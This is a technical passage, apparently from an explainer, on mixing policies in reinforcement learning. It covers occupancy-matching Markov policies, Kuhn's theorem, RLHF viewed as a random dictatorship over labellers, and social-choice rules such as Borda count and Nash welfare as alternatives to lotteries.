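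π(a|s) = Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ(s)πᵢ(a|s) / Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ(s).

Member i's weight in state s is now proportional to wᵢdᵢ(s). If all members visit a state equally often, their weights there are the original wᵢ, and the matching policy acts in that state as per-step mixing would.

In the corridor, both members start in the middle, so the matching policy goes left or right from there with probability 0.5 each. Only R visits the states to the right of the middle, so the policy always goes right in them, and it likewise always goes left in the states to the left. The agent therefore walks straight to one end in every episode, as it does under the lottery. Under per-step mixing with N = 12, it did so in only one episode out of 2,048.

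Members' routes often overlap more than this. Hazan and colleagues used an environment with six states to show that averaging two policies' action probabilities in each state does not necessarily average how often they visit each state. From the start, going left leads to A and going right leads to B. From A, the agent can go left to X or right to Y, and from B it can go left to Y or right to Z. The table gives example probabilities of going left.

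| State | Member 1 | Member 2 | Per-step mixing | Matching policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Each member reaches X, Y and Z with probability 1/3 each, so the lottery does too. Per-step mixing with equal weights reaches X and Z with probability 3/8 each and Y with probability 1/4. Equal weights are wrong because Member 1 visits A twice as often as Member 2 does, so Member 1's weight should be 2/3 in A and, by the same reasoning, 1/3 in B. The matching policy uses these weights and reaches X, Y and Z with probability 1/3 each.

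The formula works because visits obey a conservation law. If p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, then the visits d of a Markov policy π satisfy

d(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ d(s)π(a|s)P(s′|s, a),

where the sum is over all states s and actions a. Each member's visits satisfy this equation for that member's own policy. Taking the weighted average of these equations shows that the lottery's visits satisfy it for the matching policy. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution for a given policy, so the matching policy must have the same visits as the lottery.

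### How general is the result?

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) proved a much broader version in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*. For any policy, even one whose actions depend on the episode's whole history, there is a Markov policy with the same occupancy. The theorem covers lotteries over members, members that change during the episode, and infinite sets of states and actions.

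A matching Markov policy exists if a condition called σ-finiteness holds. The state-action pairs must divide into countably many sets, each of which the agent visits a finite number of times on average. Discounting guarantees this, because the total discounted number of visits cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). Without discounting, the condition holds if every deterministic Markov policy finishes the episode in a finite number of steps on average. If the condition fails, there may be no matching Markov policy.

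The simpler cases were already familiar. Hazan and colleagues took their version from a textbook, and *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) describes the equivalence as well known.

If every reward depends only on the current state and action, the expected return is each state-action pair's reward times its occupancy, summed over all pairs. The matching policy therefore has the same expected return as the lottery. This is true for each member's own rewards, even if the members have different goals, because the occupancy is the same.

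The matching policy is hard to find because the numbers dᵢ(s) depend on how the environment responds to each member, which an exploring agent does not yet know. Changing one member's policy can also alter the correct weights in many states. Running the lottery requires none of this information, so it is usually easier to run it first and work out the matching policy afterwards.

Recorded episodes are enough to estimate the Markov policy. The estimated probability of action a in state s is the sum of γᵗ over all the times the agent took a in s, divided by the sum of γᵗ over all its visits to s, where t is the step of the episode. Laroche and colleagues point out that counting every step equally would give a biased estimate if the recorded behaviour depended on memory. Their method also applies to a learning system whose members change from one episode to the next. The policies it used in N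 episodes form a lottery with weight 1/N each, and one Markov policy matches that lottery's occupancy.

Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, built an algorithm for tasks where the agent must maximise one expected total while keeping others above set limits. Earlier algorithms of this type guaranteed good results only for a policy drawn at random from all those used in training. The new algorithm identifies a set of deterministic policies and learns the weights of a good lottery over them. It then estimates the lottery's occupancy and uses it to construct a single policy.

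### Turning a policy into a lottery

Conversely, Zhou and colleagues prove that, for episodes of a fixed length, every Markov policy has the same occupancy as some lottery that draws one deterministic policy at the start of the episode. In their setting, a policy can depend on the number of steps taken as well as on the state.

The agent can construct the lottery by making all its random choices before the episode. It picks an action for every combination of state and step, using the policy's own probabilities, and then follows the resulting plan. It meets each combination at most once, so picking the actions in advance is equivalent to picking them on arrival. If the policy chooses randomly between two actions in ten of these combinations, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans.

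Far fewer deterministic policies are enough if only the expected returns have to match. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau proved in December 2025 that, for a task with d rewards, a lottery over at most d + 1 deterministic policies can reproduce all d expected returns of any policy. A delivery robot with separate rewards for speed and safety would need at most three policies, even if its ensemble had fifty members, though the three might not be among the fifty. According to the paper, the result is new even for a single reward, where two policies are enough.

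The reason is geometric. A policy's d expected returns are the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space, and a lottery's point is the weighted average of its members' points. In a plane, for example, any point inside a polygon also lies inside a triangle formed by three of its corners. The theorem requires every policy to finish the task eventually and very long episodes to become negligible at a rate that holds for all policies.

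Matching the whole occupancy can take more policies. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau show that p + 1 deterministic policies are enough, where p is the number of independent ways to vary the policy without introducing a state or action that it never uses. A policy that chooses randomly between two actions in each of ten states has p = 10, so it needs at most 11 deterministic policies instead of 1,024.

### Same visits, different paths

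Two policies with the same occupancy can follow different paths. Suppose a road has two junctions, and the routes from the first junction meet again before the second. Member 1 turns left at both junctions, Member 2 turns right at both, and each has a weight of 0.5. The lottery produces left-left half the time and right-right the other half.

Both members visit each junction once, so the matching policy turns left with probability 0.5 at each. It produces left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right with probability 1/4 each, so half the time the agent takes a path that neither member would have taken. A memoryless policy can rule out both left-right and right-left only by turning the same way with certainty at both junctions, which means always following the same member. The lecture notes *Games in Extensive Form* use this example to show what a player loses by forgetting an earlier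 move.

Suppose a left turn earns 1 at the first junction and 2 at the second, with no discounting, and right turns earn nothing.

| Path | Return | Lottery | Matching policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-left | 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Left-right | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Right-left | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Right-right | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The expected return is 1.5 in both cases, but the lottery always earns either 0 or 3, while the matching policy often earns something in between. This difference would matter to a designer who cared about the worst episodes, or for an algorithm that learns from the total return of each episode.

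If the reward depends on the whole path, even the expected return can differ. A reward of 1 for turning the same way twice would give the lottery an expected return of 1 and the matching policy 0.5. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the state includes everything the reward depends on. If the state at the second junction included the earlier turn, the matching policy would always repeat it.

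In the corridor, the agent's position already serves as such a record. An agent to the right of the middle must have gone right, so its position shows which member is in charge. But at the second junction, the agent's position doesn't show which way it turned earlier.

Laroche and colleagues give an even simpler example with one state and two actions, "continue" and "stop". A policy continues n times and then stops. For n = 3 and γ = 0.9, the discounted count is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 for continuing and 0.9³ = 0.729 for stopping. The matching Markov policy stops with probability 0.729/3.439, or about 0.21, at every step, so its episodes vary in length. A lottery that draws a policy that never stops with probability 0.271, and one that stops immediately with probability 0.729, also has the same occupancy. All three have the same expected discounted return for any reward on the two actions,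 but they would look different to somebody watching the agent.

Laroche and colleagues also prove that, over any finite number of steps, every path the original policy can produce has some chance of occurring under the matching policy. But the matching policy can also produce paths that the original cannot, as in the junction example.

### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists distinguish two ways of randomising in a game with several moves. A mixed strategy chooses a complete plan at random before play begins, while a behaviour strategy makes a separate random choice at each decision (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013, *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem*). Per-episode sampling is a mixed strategy if the members are deterministic, and a Markov policy is a behaviour strategy for a player who remembers only the current state.

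Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with a behaviour strategy that gives every path the same probability, whatever the other players do. Perfect recall means the player never forgets anything they knew earlier, including their own moves. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, note that Kuhn also proved the converse, which most textbooks leave out. If every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, the game has perfect recall.

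Replacing a behaviour strategy with a mixed one requires less memory than the reverse. It is enough that the player never faces the same decision twice without realising it. *Games in Extensive Form* gives an example where this condition fails. A player who cannot tell two moves apart chooses left or right at random each time, and can therefore go left and then right. A plan made in advance has only one instruction for both moves, so it can produce only left-left or right-right. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by including the step number in each decision.

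Foo and Schipper extended the theorem to games in which players may be unaware of some possible moves. They found that good memory is then not enough, because a player who cannot conceive of what happened might believe in a false past. Their version therefore adds a condition that rules out such beliefs.

### Copying the lottery with memory

Kuhn's theorem implies that a reinforcement-learning agent that remembers its own actions can produce exactly the same distribution of paths as the lottery without drawing a member. The agent calculates the probability that each member would be in charge, given what it has done so far, and uses these probabilities to average the members' action probabilities.

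Let h be the history of the episode up to step t, with states s₀, …, s_t and actions a₀, …, a_{t−1}. The posterior probability that member i is the dictator is

bᵢ(h) = wᵢ Πₖ πᵢ(aₖ|sₖ) / Σⱼ wⱼ Πₖ πⱼ(aₖ|sₖ),

where the products run over the earlier steps k = 0, …, t − 1. The agent then takes action a with probability

π(a|h) = Σᵢ bᵢ(h)πᵢ(a|s_t).

At the start of the episode there are no earlier actions, so bᵢ = wᵢ. At the second junction, an agent that has already turned left gives Member 1 a posterior of 1 and turns left again, so the unwanted paths no longer occur.

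The members in an earlier example had weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and went left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. Suppose they go left with the same probabilities in the next state.

| Actions so far | Posterior for the first member | Probability of going left next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Left | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Right | 0.16 | 0.31 |

The probability of going left twice is 0.62 × 0.81, or about 0.50. The lottery gives the same result, since 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.2² is also about 0.50. Per-step mixing gives only 0.62², or about 0.38.

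The single policy gives a sequence of actions the same probability as the lottery does. At each step, the policy's probability of the chosen action is a fraction. The numerator is Σᵢ wᵢ Πₖ πᵢ(aₖ|sₖ) with the new action included, and the denominator is the same sum without it. When these fractions are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves the lottery's probability for the whole sequence.

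The environment's transition probabilities cancel out of the formula for bᵢ because the environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever member chose it. This policy can therefore run in an unknown environment, unlike the matching Markov policy. It needs only the members' action probabilities and one running product for each member.

The matching Markov policy uses a version of the same posterior that depends on the current state but not on how the agent got there. In state s, it weights member i by the probability that member i is in charge given s, with later visits to s counting for less because of discounting.

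The heads of bootstrapped DQN act greedily, so each action rules out every head that would have acted differently. Suppose four of ten heads would go up from the start. If the agent goes up, each of those four has a posterior probability of 1/4. If three of them would go up again, the agent does so with probability 3/4. The set of possible dictators shrinks whenever the remaining heads disagree, even though the agent never draws one.

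An observer who sees only states and actions cannot tell this agent from one that drew a head at the start, so the behaviour alone does not show that a draw took place. Drawing a head is one way to implement the behaviour, and it takes less computation because the system has to store only one number and evaluate one head, while the agent with a posterior must evaluate every head that is still possible.

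### Evidence about the dictator and evidence about the world

Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, use a posterior that ignores the agent's own actions as evidence. They consider an agent that has several hypotheses about its environment and knows the best policy for each one. Let θ stand for a hypothesis and oₖ for what the agent observes after action aₖ. The posterior probability of θ is proportional to

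P(θ) Πₖ P(oₖ|θ, earlier observations, actions up to aₖ).

The actions help to predict the observations, but the probability of choosing those actions does not appear. In the causal theory Ortega and Braun use, the agent's actions are interventions, meaning the agent sets them itself. An agent that decides to go right therefore learns nothing about where the reward is until it sees what happens, just as someone who moves a barometer's needle by hand learns nothing about the weather.

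If the agent treated its own actions as evidence about the environment, it would confirm its own guesses. Suppose it thinks the reward is equally likely to be at the left or right end of a corridor. It draws the hypothesis "right" and takes one step right. If it counted this step as evidence, it would become certain that the reward was on the right without having observed anything relevant.

The two posteriors answer different questions.

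| Information | Evidence about which member is in charge? | Evidence about the environment? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | Yes | No |
| The environment's responses | No | Yes |

To copy posterior sampling without an explicit draw, an agent must update two things. Between episodes, it uses its observations to update the weights of the hypotheses. During an episode, it keeps those weights fixed as its prior over members and uses its own actions to update the posterior.

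Ortega and Braun's formula for the next action uses only the posterior over environments, so following it is equivalent to drawing a new hypothesis before each action. In the corridor, this posterior stays at 0.5 for each end until the agent reaches one, so the agent wanders as it does under per-step mixing. Its beliefs about the reward are correct, but it needs some record of its earlier actions to keep moving in the same direction.

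### Compiling a lottery over people into one model

In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for the query-answering system described earlier. Each query offers two possible responses, and a list of numbers α describes how their features differ. Person n weights the features by a list θₙ, and gets α·θₙ more utility from the first response than from the second. A model with parameter θ chooses the first response with probability σ(α·θ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

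The paper summarises everything a model does by its impact, which is the average over queries of

α(σ(α·θ) − ½).

The ½ is the coin-toss baseline against which the model is compared. A person's expected utility is the sum of the impact's components weighted by θₙ. Impact therefore plays the same role as occupancy in reinforcement learning, where the expected return is the sum of occupancies weighted by the rewards.

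The impact of a lottery over people is the weighted average of the impacts of their ideal models, so a new draw for each query gives everyone the same expected utility as a single draw. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that one fixed parameter can have the same impact as the lottery. A developer therefore does not need to store a separate model for each person and choose among them at random.

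Suppose there is a single query, α = 1, and people with a total weight of 0.6 prefer the first response while the others prefer the second. Setting θ = 0.405 makes the model choose the first response with probability 0.6, as the lottery would. If everyone prefers the first response, the lottery chooses it with certainty. No finite θ can make the model do that, but the model gets closer as θ grows. In general, an exact match exists when the lottery's impact lies strictly inside the set of impacts that models can achieve, and otherwise a model can come as close as desired.

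The compiled model may still answer individual queries differently from the lottery. Suppose half of the queries have α = 1 and half have α = 2, and opinion is divided the same way on both types. The lottery chooses the first response 60% of the time for both. With the matching parameter of about 0.244, the compiled model chooses it 56% of the time when α = 1 and 62% when α = 2. These differences cancel out in everyone's expected utility.

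### Preference training as a lottery over labellers

Developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and the developer pools their choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, in their setting, the trained model has the same impact as a lottery that picks a random labeller for each query and copies the choice that labeller would make. This holds only if the model faces the same mix of queries in training and in use.

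The procedure is a true random dictatorship only if two further conditions hold. Labellers must always choose the response they prefer, and each labeller's share of the labels must be the same for every query. Those shares are then the weights in the lottery. A developer therefore sets the weights by deciding how much each person labels, even without thinking about voting.

Labellers who make random errors can gain influence by exaggerating their preferences. In the standard model of such errors, a person who prefers a response by 1 unit chooses it 73% of the time, and one who prefers it by 3 units chooses it 95% of the time. The first person can therefore exaggerate by choosing it 95% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating more always helps, so there is no best false report. A random dictatorship prevents this because it ignores the strength of preferences.

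But ignoring the strength of preferences can greatly reduce total value. In the earlier example of nine members who slightly prefer left and one who strongly prefers right, the lottery's total value averages about 14, compared with 104 for always going right and 54 for a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for any fixed set of lottery weights, some preferences make the lottery achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total utility, unless the measure of total utility counts only one person.

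The losses were smaller in four sets of real human choices. The majority margin in the table is the average difference between the share of people favouring the more popular option and the share favouring the less popular one. It is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if opinion is evenly divided.

| Type of choice | Utility lost by an equal-weight lottery | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
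| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food distribution by a charity | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The lottery lost less where people agreed more, though a loss of 42% is still large. But when choices were nearly deterministic, utility varied less from person to person under the lottery than under RLHF or the model with the highest total utility.

All these results assume that utility is linear in a fixed set of features. The features can include squares and products, so utility need not be linear in the original variables. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the assumption by adding squared terms, which clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation. Ignoring those terms would have reduced total utility by at most 4% in each of the four datasets. A more serious limitation is that the features may omit something people care about, or training may change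 how the model represents its responses.

### Why queries are different from steps

The formula for the matching policy explains why a new draw for each query is harmless here but a new draw for each step can be disastrous in the corridor. Queries arrive in fixed proportions, whatever the system answered before, so any given query would come up equally often for every person's ideal model. The visit number dᵢ(s) is therefore the same for every person i, and the weights stay at wᵢ. In the corridor, a step to the right changes which states the agent can reach next, so L and R visit different states and need different weights.

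A long conversation is more like an episode because each answer affects what the user asks next, so drawing a new member for every reply could also do harm.

Even when queries are independent, the result covers only utilities that are sums over queries. Suppose a company asks a system to choose a date format for each of two documents, and cares only that the formats match. If each format has half the weight, a single draw for both documents always gives matching formats, but a separate draw for each document does so only half the time. This is the same problem as with the two junctions, and a memoryless model has it too.

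## Do members do better under the lottery or under a compromise?

Every member does better under a compromise if they all value it above their average return from the lottery. The lottery gives each member a chance of its favourite policy, but it never selects a policy that is good for everyone and no member's favourite. The lottery also has an advantage when members disagree about facts, because following one member's estimates can show whether those estimates are right.

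### Before and after the draw

Suppose two members each value their own favourite policy at 1 and the other's at 0. An even lottery gives each an expected return of 0.5, so both would do better under a compromise policy they each value at 0.7, and worse under one they each value at 0.4.

Random dictatorship is ex post efficient, but this describes only the result of the draw. If the draw selects the first member's favourite, switching to the 0.7 compromise would lower that member's return by 0.3. A lottery is ex ante efficient if, before the draw, no other policy or lottery would raise one member's expected return without lowering another's. With the 0.7 compromise available, the even lottery is ex ante inefficient, although both of its possible results are ex post efficient.

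Changing the weights does not solve the problem. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the lottery gives the members expected values of 0.8 and 0.2, so the first member does better than under the compromise. But a lottery that chose the first member's favourite with probability 0.4 and the compromise with probability 0.6 would give them 0.82 and 0.42, which is better for both.

The lottery becomes easier to beat as the number of members grows. If ten members each value only their own favourite, an equal lottery gives each 0.1, so any compromise worth more than 0.1 to everyone is better. Overlapping interests make the lottery harder to beat. If each of two members values the other's favourite at 0.6, an equal lottery gives both 0.8, and the 0.7 compromise is worse.

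A lottery can yield low total utility and still be the best available outcome for some members, so ex ante inefficiency is different from the unbounded loss of total utility that Wojtowicz and colleagues proved possible. Replacing the lottery with a Markov policy that has the same occupancy leaves every member's expected return unchanged, so it does not remove the inefficiency.

### The line between the favourites

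On a graph, each policy is a point whose coordinates are the members' expected returns. A mixture of two policies lies on the straight line between them, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves. In the example, the favourites are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an even lottery between them gives (0.5, 0.5). A compromise at (0.7, 0.7) lies beyond the line and gives both members more than the even lottery does, while one at (0.4, 0.4) lies short of the line and gives both less.

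The lottery is ex ante efficient only if this line is on the outer boundary of the set of achievable returns. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that, if policies can be random, the set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Every efficient point then maximises some weighted sum of the returns,

λ₁J₁ + λ₂J₂ + … + λₙJₙ,

where Jᵢ is member i's expected return and the λs are positive. A lottery's score is the average of the scores of the policies it might draw, so it reaches the maximum only if all those policies do. The lottery is therefore efficient exactly when a single set of λs makes every policy it might draw a best choice.

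The λs measure how much each member's return counts, and they need not match the lottery's weights. In the two-member example, the favourites can tie only if λ₁ = λ₂. If both are 1, each favourite scores 1 and the compromise scores 1.4 or 0.8. The compromise scores higher than either favourite if both members value it at more than 0.5.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* has an example with one state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. An even lottery between the first two averages 1.5 per step for each objective, so it beats the third. If the third action gave (2, 2), it would beat the lottery on both objectives. According to the survey, designers should mix only policies whose connecting line lies on the boundary of achievable rewards. In the (2, 2) case, that means mixing the third action with one of the other two, not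 mixing those two with each other.

An agent can sometimes share out the returns within an episode instead. In the survey's original example, alternating between the first two actions with γ = 0.9 gives total returns of about 15.8 and 14.2, compared with an average of 15 each under the even lottery and 10 each from always taking the third action. The two returns add up to the same total as the lottery's averages, but both objectives get a good return in every episode. This works because the actions do not change the state. In the corridor, an agent that alternated between up and down would reach neither end.

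### Choosing a lottery on purpose

In multi-objective learning, where one system has several kinds of reward, designers sometimes want a lottery. The survey credits the per-episode version to Vamplew and colleagues, who in 2009 proposed mixing deterministic policies to achieve trade-offs that none of them achieves alone. The theorem of Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, described earlier, limits the number of policies such a mixture needs.

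The designer can choose which policies to mix, and they can include compromises. A random dictatorship can mix only the members' favourites.

Whether a lottery is desirable also depends on when the designer measures utility. Let R be the list of returns from one episode, and let u be a function that turns it into a single utility. The designer can maximise either of two quantities:

- **Utility of the average return:** u(E[R]), which averages the returns over many episodes and then applies u.
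- **Average utility:** E[u(R)], which applies u to each episode and then averages the results.

The two measures are equal if u is a weighted sum, but they can differ if u rewards balance. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which u is the sum of the logarithms of two returns. In that example, an even lottery between two extreme policies does better than a compromise by the first measure and worse by the second.

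| Policy | Utility of the average return | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Even lottery between extremes | log 25 ≈ 3.22 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| Compromise | log 16 ≈ 2.77 | log 16 ≈ 2.77 |

These figures would result if the extremes returned (9, 1) and (1, 9) and the compromise returned (4, 4). The lottery's average return is then (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. But each episode under the lottery returns an unbalanced (9, 1) or (1, 9), with a utility of log 9.

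The first measure suits a policy that will run many times, with returns that add up, as *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) notes. The second suits cases where each run matters separately. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) compares two commuters. One has a flexible employer and can make up for late days with early ones, while the other is fined for every late arrival, so a good average is not enough. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient, who cares about the result of their own treatment, not the average over all patients.

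A lottery can be fairer than any deterministic policy by the first measure. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a search for fair outcomes should therefore include random policies. By the second measure, the best policy may depend on the rewards already collected for each objective. Suppose utility is the smaller of two total returns, and the agent's last choice is between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), the first option is better, with a final utility of 7 instead of 3. If it has collected (5, 0), the second is better, with a final utility of 5 instead of 4.

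Some lotteries are unacceptable even if their average outcome is good. Hayes and colleagues mention a reservoir controller that might randomly open the dam gates and flood a town.

They also object to treating objectives as voters at all. Voting rules balance the interests of separate agents, whereas a single user's objectives may differ in importance, and the value of one may depend on another. A delivery robot's owner might accept a slower trip only up to a certain delay, and a vote between a "speed" member and a "safety" member cannot represent that limit. The members' returns matter in themselves only if the members represent different people. If they all serve one person, that person's utility should decide between the lottery and the compromise.

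### The combination lock

When members disagree about facts, the lottery can rule out an option that every member estimates would be better. A reader's comment on *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* describes a suitcase with a six-digit lock. On each turn, the agent can enter a code or pass. The reward is 10 for the right code, 1 for a wrong one, and 9 for passing.

Each of the million possible codes is a separate hypothesis, and under each of them the best action is to enter that code. Passing is not the best action under any hypothesis, so Thompson sampling never passes. If all the codes are equally likely, its first guess has an expected payoff of

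10 × 0.000001 + 1 × 0.999999 = 1.000009.

Whichever code is right, passing yields a reward of 9 and the lottery yields 1.000009 on average. So the lottery is ex ante inefficient by a wide margin, even though every action it selects is optimal under some hypothesis.

The failure happens because each hypothesis contributes only its best action. Garrabrant's geometric average is not the cause, since, as the reader pointed out, the plurality rule fails in the same way. Combining the hypotheses into one changes the choice, as in the earlier example with actions a, b and c. The agent would then pass until it learned the code.

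Garrabrant replied that Thompson sampling combines two ideas, reducing each hypothesis to its favourite action and taking a geometric average across hypotheses. Using only the first gives the plurality rule, while using only the second gives something like Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over some zero point. If payoffs are measured from zero, Nash bargaining between the hypotheses would result in passing.

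But the choice Nash bargaining makes depends on where the zero point is set. Suppose one of two equally likely hypotheses values action a at 3 and action b at 0, and the other values them at 0 and 1. If the zero point is 0, Nash bargaining chooses a with probability 1/2. If it is −1, the probability is 5/6. Thompson sampling avoids this because it uses only the probability of choosing each hypothesis's favourite action, which has a natural zero. Garrabrant also defended Thompson sampling for its good long-run guarantees, but otherwise accepted that the two ideas need not go together.

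### What the lottery buys

The lock example assumes that the agent cares only about the current turn. If it will face the same lock again, a wrong guess has some value because it rules out a code.

Suppose there are n codes and T turns, with T at least n, and the agent never repeats a wrong guess. If it finds the code on guess k, it has lost 8 on each of the k − 1 earlier turns, compared with passing. It then gains 1 on each of the remaining T − k + 1 turns. Its overall gain is T − 9(k − 1), and since every value of k is equally likely, the average gain is

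T − 9(n − 1)/2.

With ten codes, guessing is worthwhile if the agent has more than 40 turns. With a million codes, it needs about 4.5 million.

The agent gives up much less reward to gain information when one episode is enough to learn what it needs. Suppose a corridor has a reward of 1 at one end, the agent does not know which, and a side exit always gives 0.9. Following a randomly drawn member to one end earns 0.5 on average in the first episode and reveals where the reward is. The agent then earns 1 in every later episode. Its total reward is higher on average than if it always took the side exit, provided there are more than five episodes.

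The lottery is therefore worthwhile when trials sacrifice little reward, their results are informative and the agent has many chances to use what it learns. Thompson sampling doesn't account for these conditions. An agent using it would guess at the lock even on the last turn, when the information is useless.

The loss from the lottery tends to shrink over time. In Garrabrant's sketch of the long-run argument, each wrong action lowers, on average, the weight of every hypothesis that overrated it, relative to the weight of the true hypothesis. As the remaining hypotheses come to agree, the agent explores less. But if the members disagree about goals, every member loses something in each episode of an inefficient lottery and gets no useful information in return.

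### Voting rules that can choose a compromise

Alamdari and colleagues developed several rules that use each member's ranking of policies, not just its favourite. A policy's rank is the share of all possible policies that the member likes less, measured by volume in the space of occupancies. The rules use ranks rather than the sum of the members' returns because doubling one member's rewards could change which policy has the highest sum, even though that member's preferences would be the same.

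Several rules follow from this definition:

- **Borda count** chooses the policy with the highest total rank across members.
- **Approval voting** counts how many members rank a policy above a fixed threshold, such as 90%.
- **Max-quantile** makes the lowest rank that any member gives the chosen policy as high as possible.
- **The proportional veto core** excludes policies that a group could block, where a group with 40% of the members can veto 40% of the policies.

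The first and third rules choose correctly in the two-member example. Suppose the task is a single decision among the two favourites and the compromise, so a policy is three probabilities, one for each option. For each option, the table shows the share of all policies that each member ranks below it.

| Value of the compromise | Ranked below the even lottery | Ranked below the compromise |
|---|---|---|
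| 0.7 | 36% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 58% | 40% |

Borda and max-quantile choose the compromise when it is worth 0.7 and the even lottery when it is worth 0.4, whereas random dictatorship always produces the lottery. Alamdari and colleagues also prove that there is always a policy that every member prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies.

The rules were tested on a simulated inspector who can monitor only one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five members cared about a different warehouse, and some members received larger penalties than others for an incident at their warehouse. Each member's returns in the table are scaled from 0 to 1. The Gini index measures inequality, and the geometric mean is low if any member does badly.

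| Rule | Gini index | Geometric mean of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total return | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Best result for the worst-off member | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Approval at 90% | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Maximising the total almost ignored one member. Plurality, which counts only favourites, came close to picking a permanent dictator. It served one arbitrary member perfectly and neglected nearly all the others. The experiment did not include a lottery. An equal lottery would have guaranteed each member only 0.2, although its actual returns could have been higher.

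These rules are harder to run than a lottery. Alamdari and colleagues needed a complete model of the environment and sampled 500,000 random policies to estimate the ranks. Their task had 243 states, and they say going beyond thousands of states, actions or members will require better algorithms. They also expect members could gain by misreporting their preferences, as in ordinary voting. Manipulation would be harder if the system inferred preferences from behaviour, since a member would have to act against its own interests to mislead the system.

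*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies social choice to writing a text that represents several people's views. Each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and each person has a policy for choosing the next one. The paper recommends maximising Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected utilities. The resulting policy is in the ex ante core, which means no group could do better by using only its proportional share of the probability. In simulations, groups could improve on a uniformly random policy and on the policy with the highest total utility, but not on the Nash policy.

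The even lottery is outside the core when the 0.7 compromise is available, because both members would gain by switching to it together. Maximizing Nash welfare, the product of the members' returns, gives the same choice here as Borda and max-quantile. The product is 0.5² = 0.25 for the lottery, 0.49 for the compromise worth 0.7, and 0.16 for the one worth 0.4.

### Equal voice as a reason to keep the lottery

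*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) defends the lottery's probabilities even when a compromise would give everyone more. It argues that fairness requires an equal say as well as good results. In its example, two children both prefer the front seat of a car to the back right, and the back right to the back left. One child always sits in the back right, while the other alternates between the front and the back left. The children may be equally happy on average, but only one ever gets the front seat.

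Under Caiata and colleagues' definition, each of N people controls 1/N of the probability and must assign all of it to their favourite options. The result is an equal-weight random dictatorship, except that someone with several favourites can divide their share among them. Caiata and colleagues accept the possible inefficiency in exchange for equal representation. In their experiments, the policies lost little total utility or equality.

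These policies maximise the product of people's decision shares, whereas Nash welfare is the product of their expected returns. A person's decision share is the total probability of that person's favourite options. In the two-member example, the even lottery gives both members a decision share of 0.5, for a product of 0.25. The compromise gives both a share of 0, however much they like it, because it is neither member's favourite. Maximising the product of decision shares therefore always selects the lottery here, while maximising the product of expected returns selects the compromise if it is good enough. Garrabrant described the same difference between Thompson sampling and Nash bargaining.

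The argument for an equal say draws on psychological evidence that people value being heard. Caiata and colleagues mention a woman who left traffic court angry because nobody had listened to her evidence, even though the judge had dismissed her case. This argument doesn't apply to the heads of bootstrapped DQN, which are all estimates of the same reward. It is stronger if the members represent people, but those people might still unanimously prefer the compromise. Caiata and colleagues also prove that, with N people, their policies give each person at least 1/N of the highest utility that person could get. With two members, that minimum is 0.5, which the 0.7 compromise also meets.

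## Can one utility function account for the lottery?

A single utility function can account for the lottery only if it gives all the members' favourites exactly the same utility. Even then it fits only one set of options, because a small bonus for one favourite breaks the tie but usually leaves the lottery unchanged. The lottery's choices still follow the strict rules that apply to an agent that draws its utility function at random.

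### Randomising only between ties

The expected utility of a lottery is an average, so it cannot exceed the utility of the best option in the lottery. Let M be the highest utility available. A lottery p falls short of M by

M − U(p) = Σₓ p(x)(M − U(x)).

None of these terms is negative, so the shortfall is zero only if p gives no probability to any option worth less than M. An expected-utility agent may therefore randomise between options that tie for best, but any other lottery lowers its expected utility below M.

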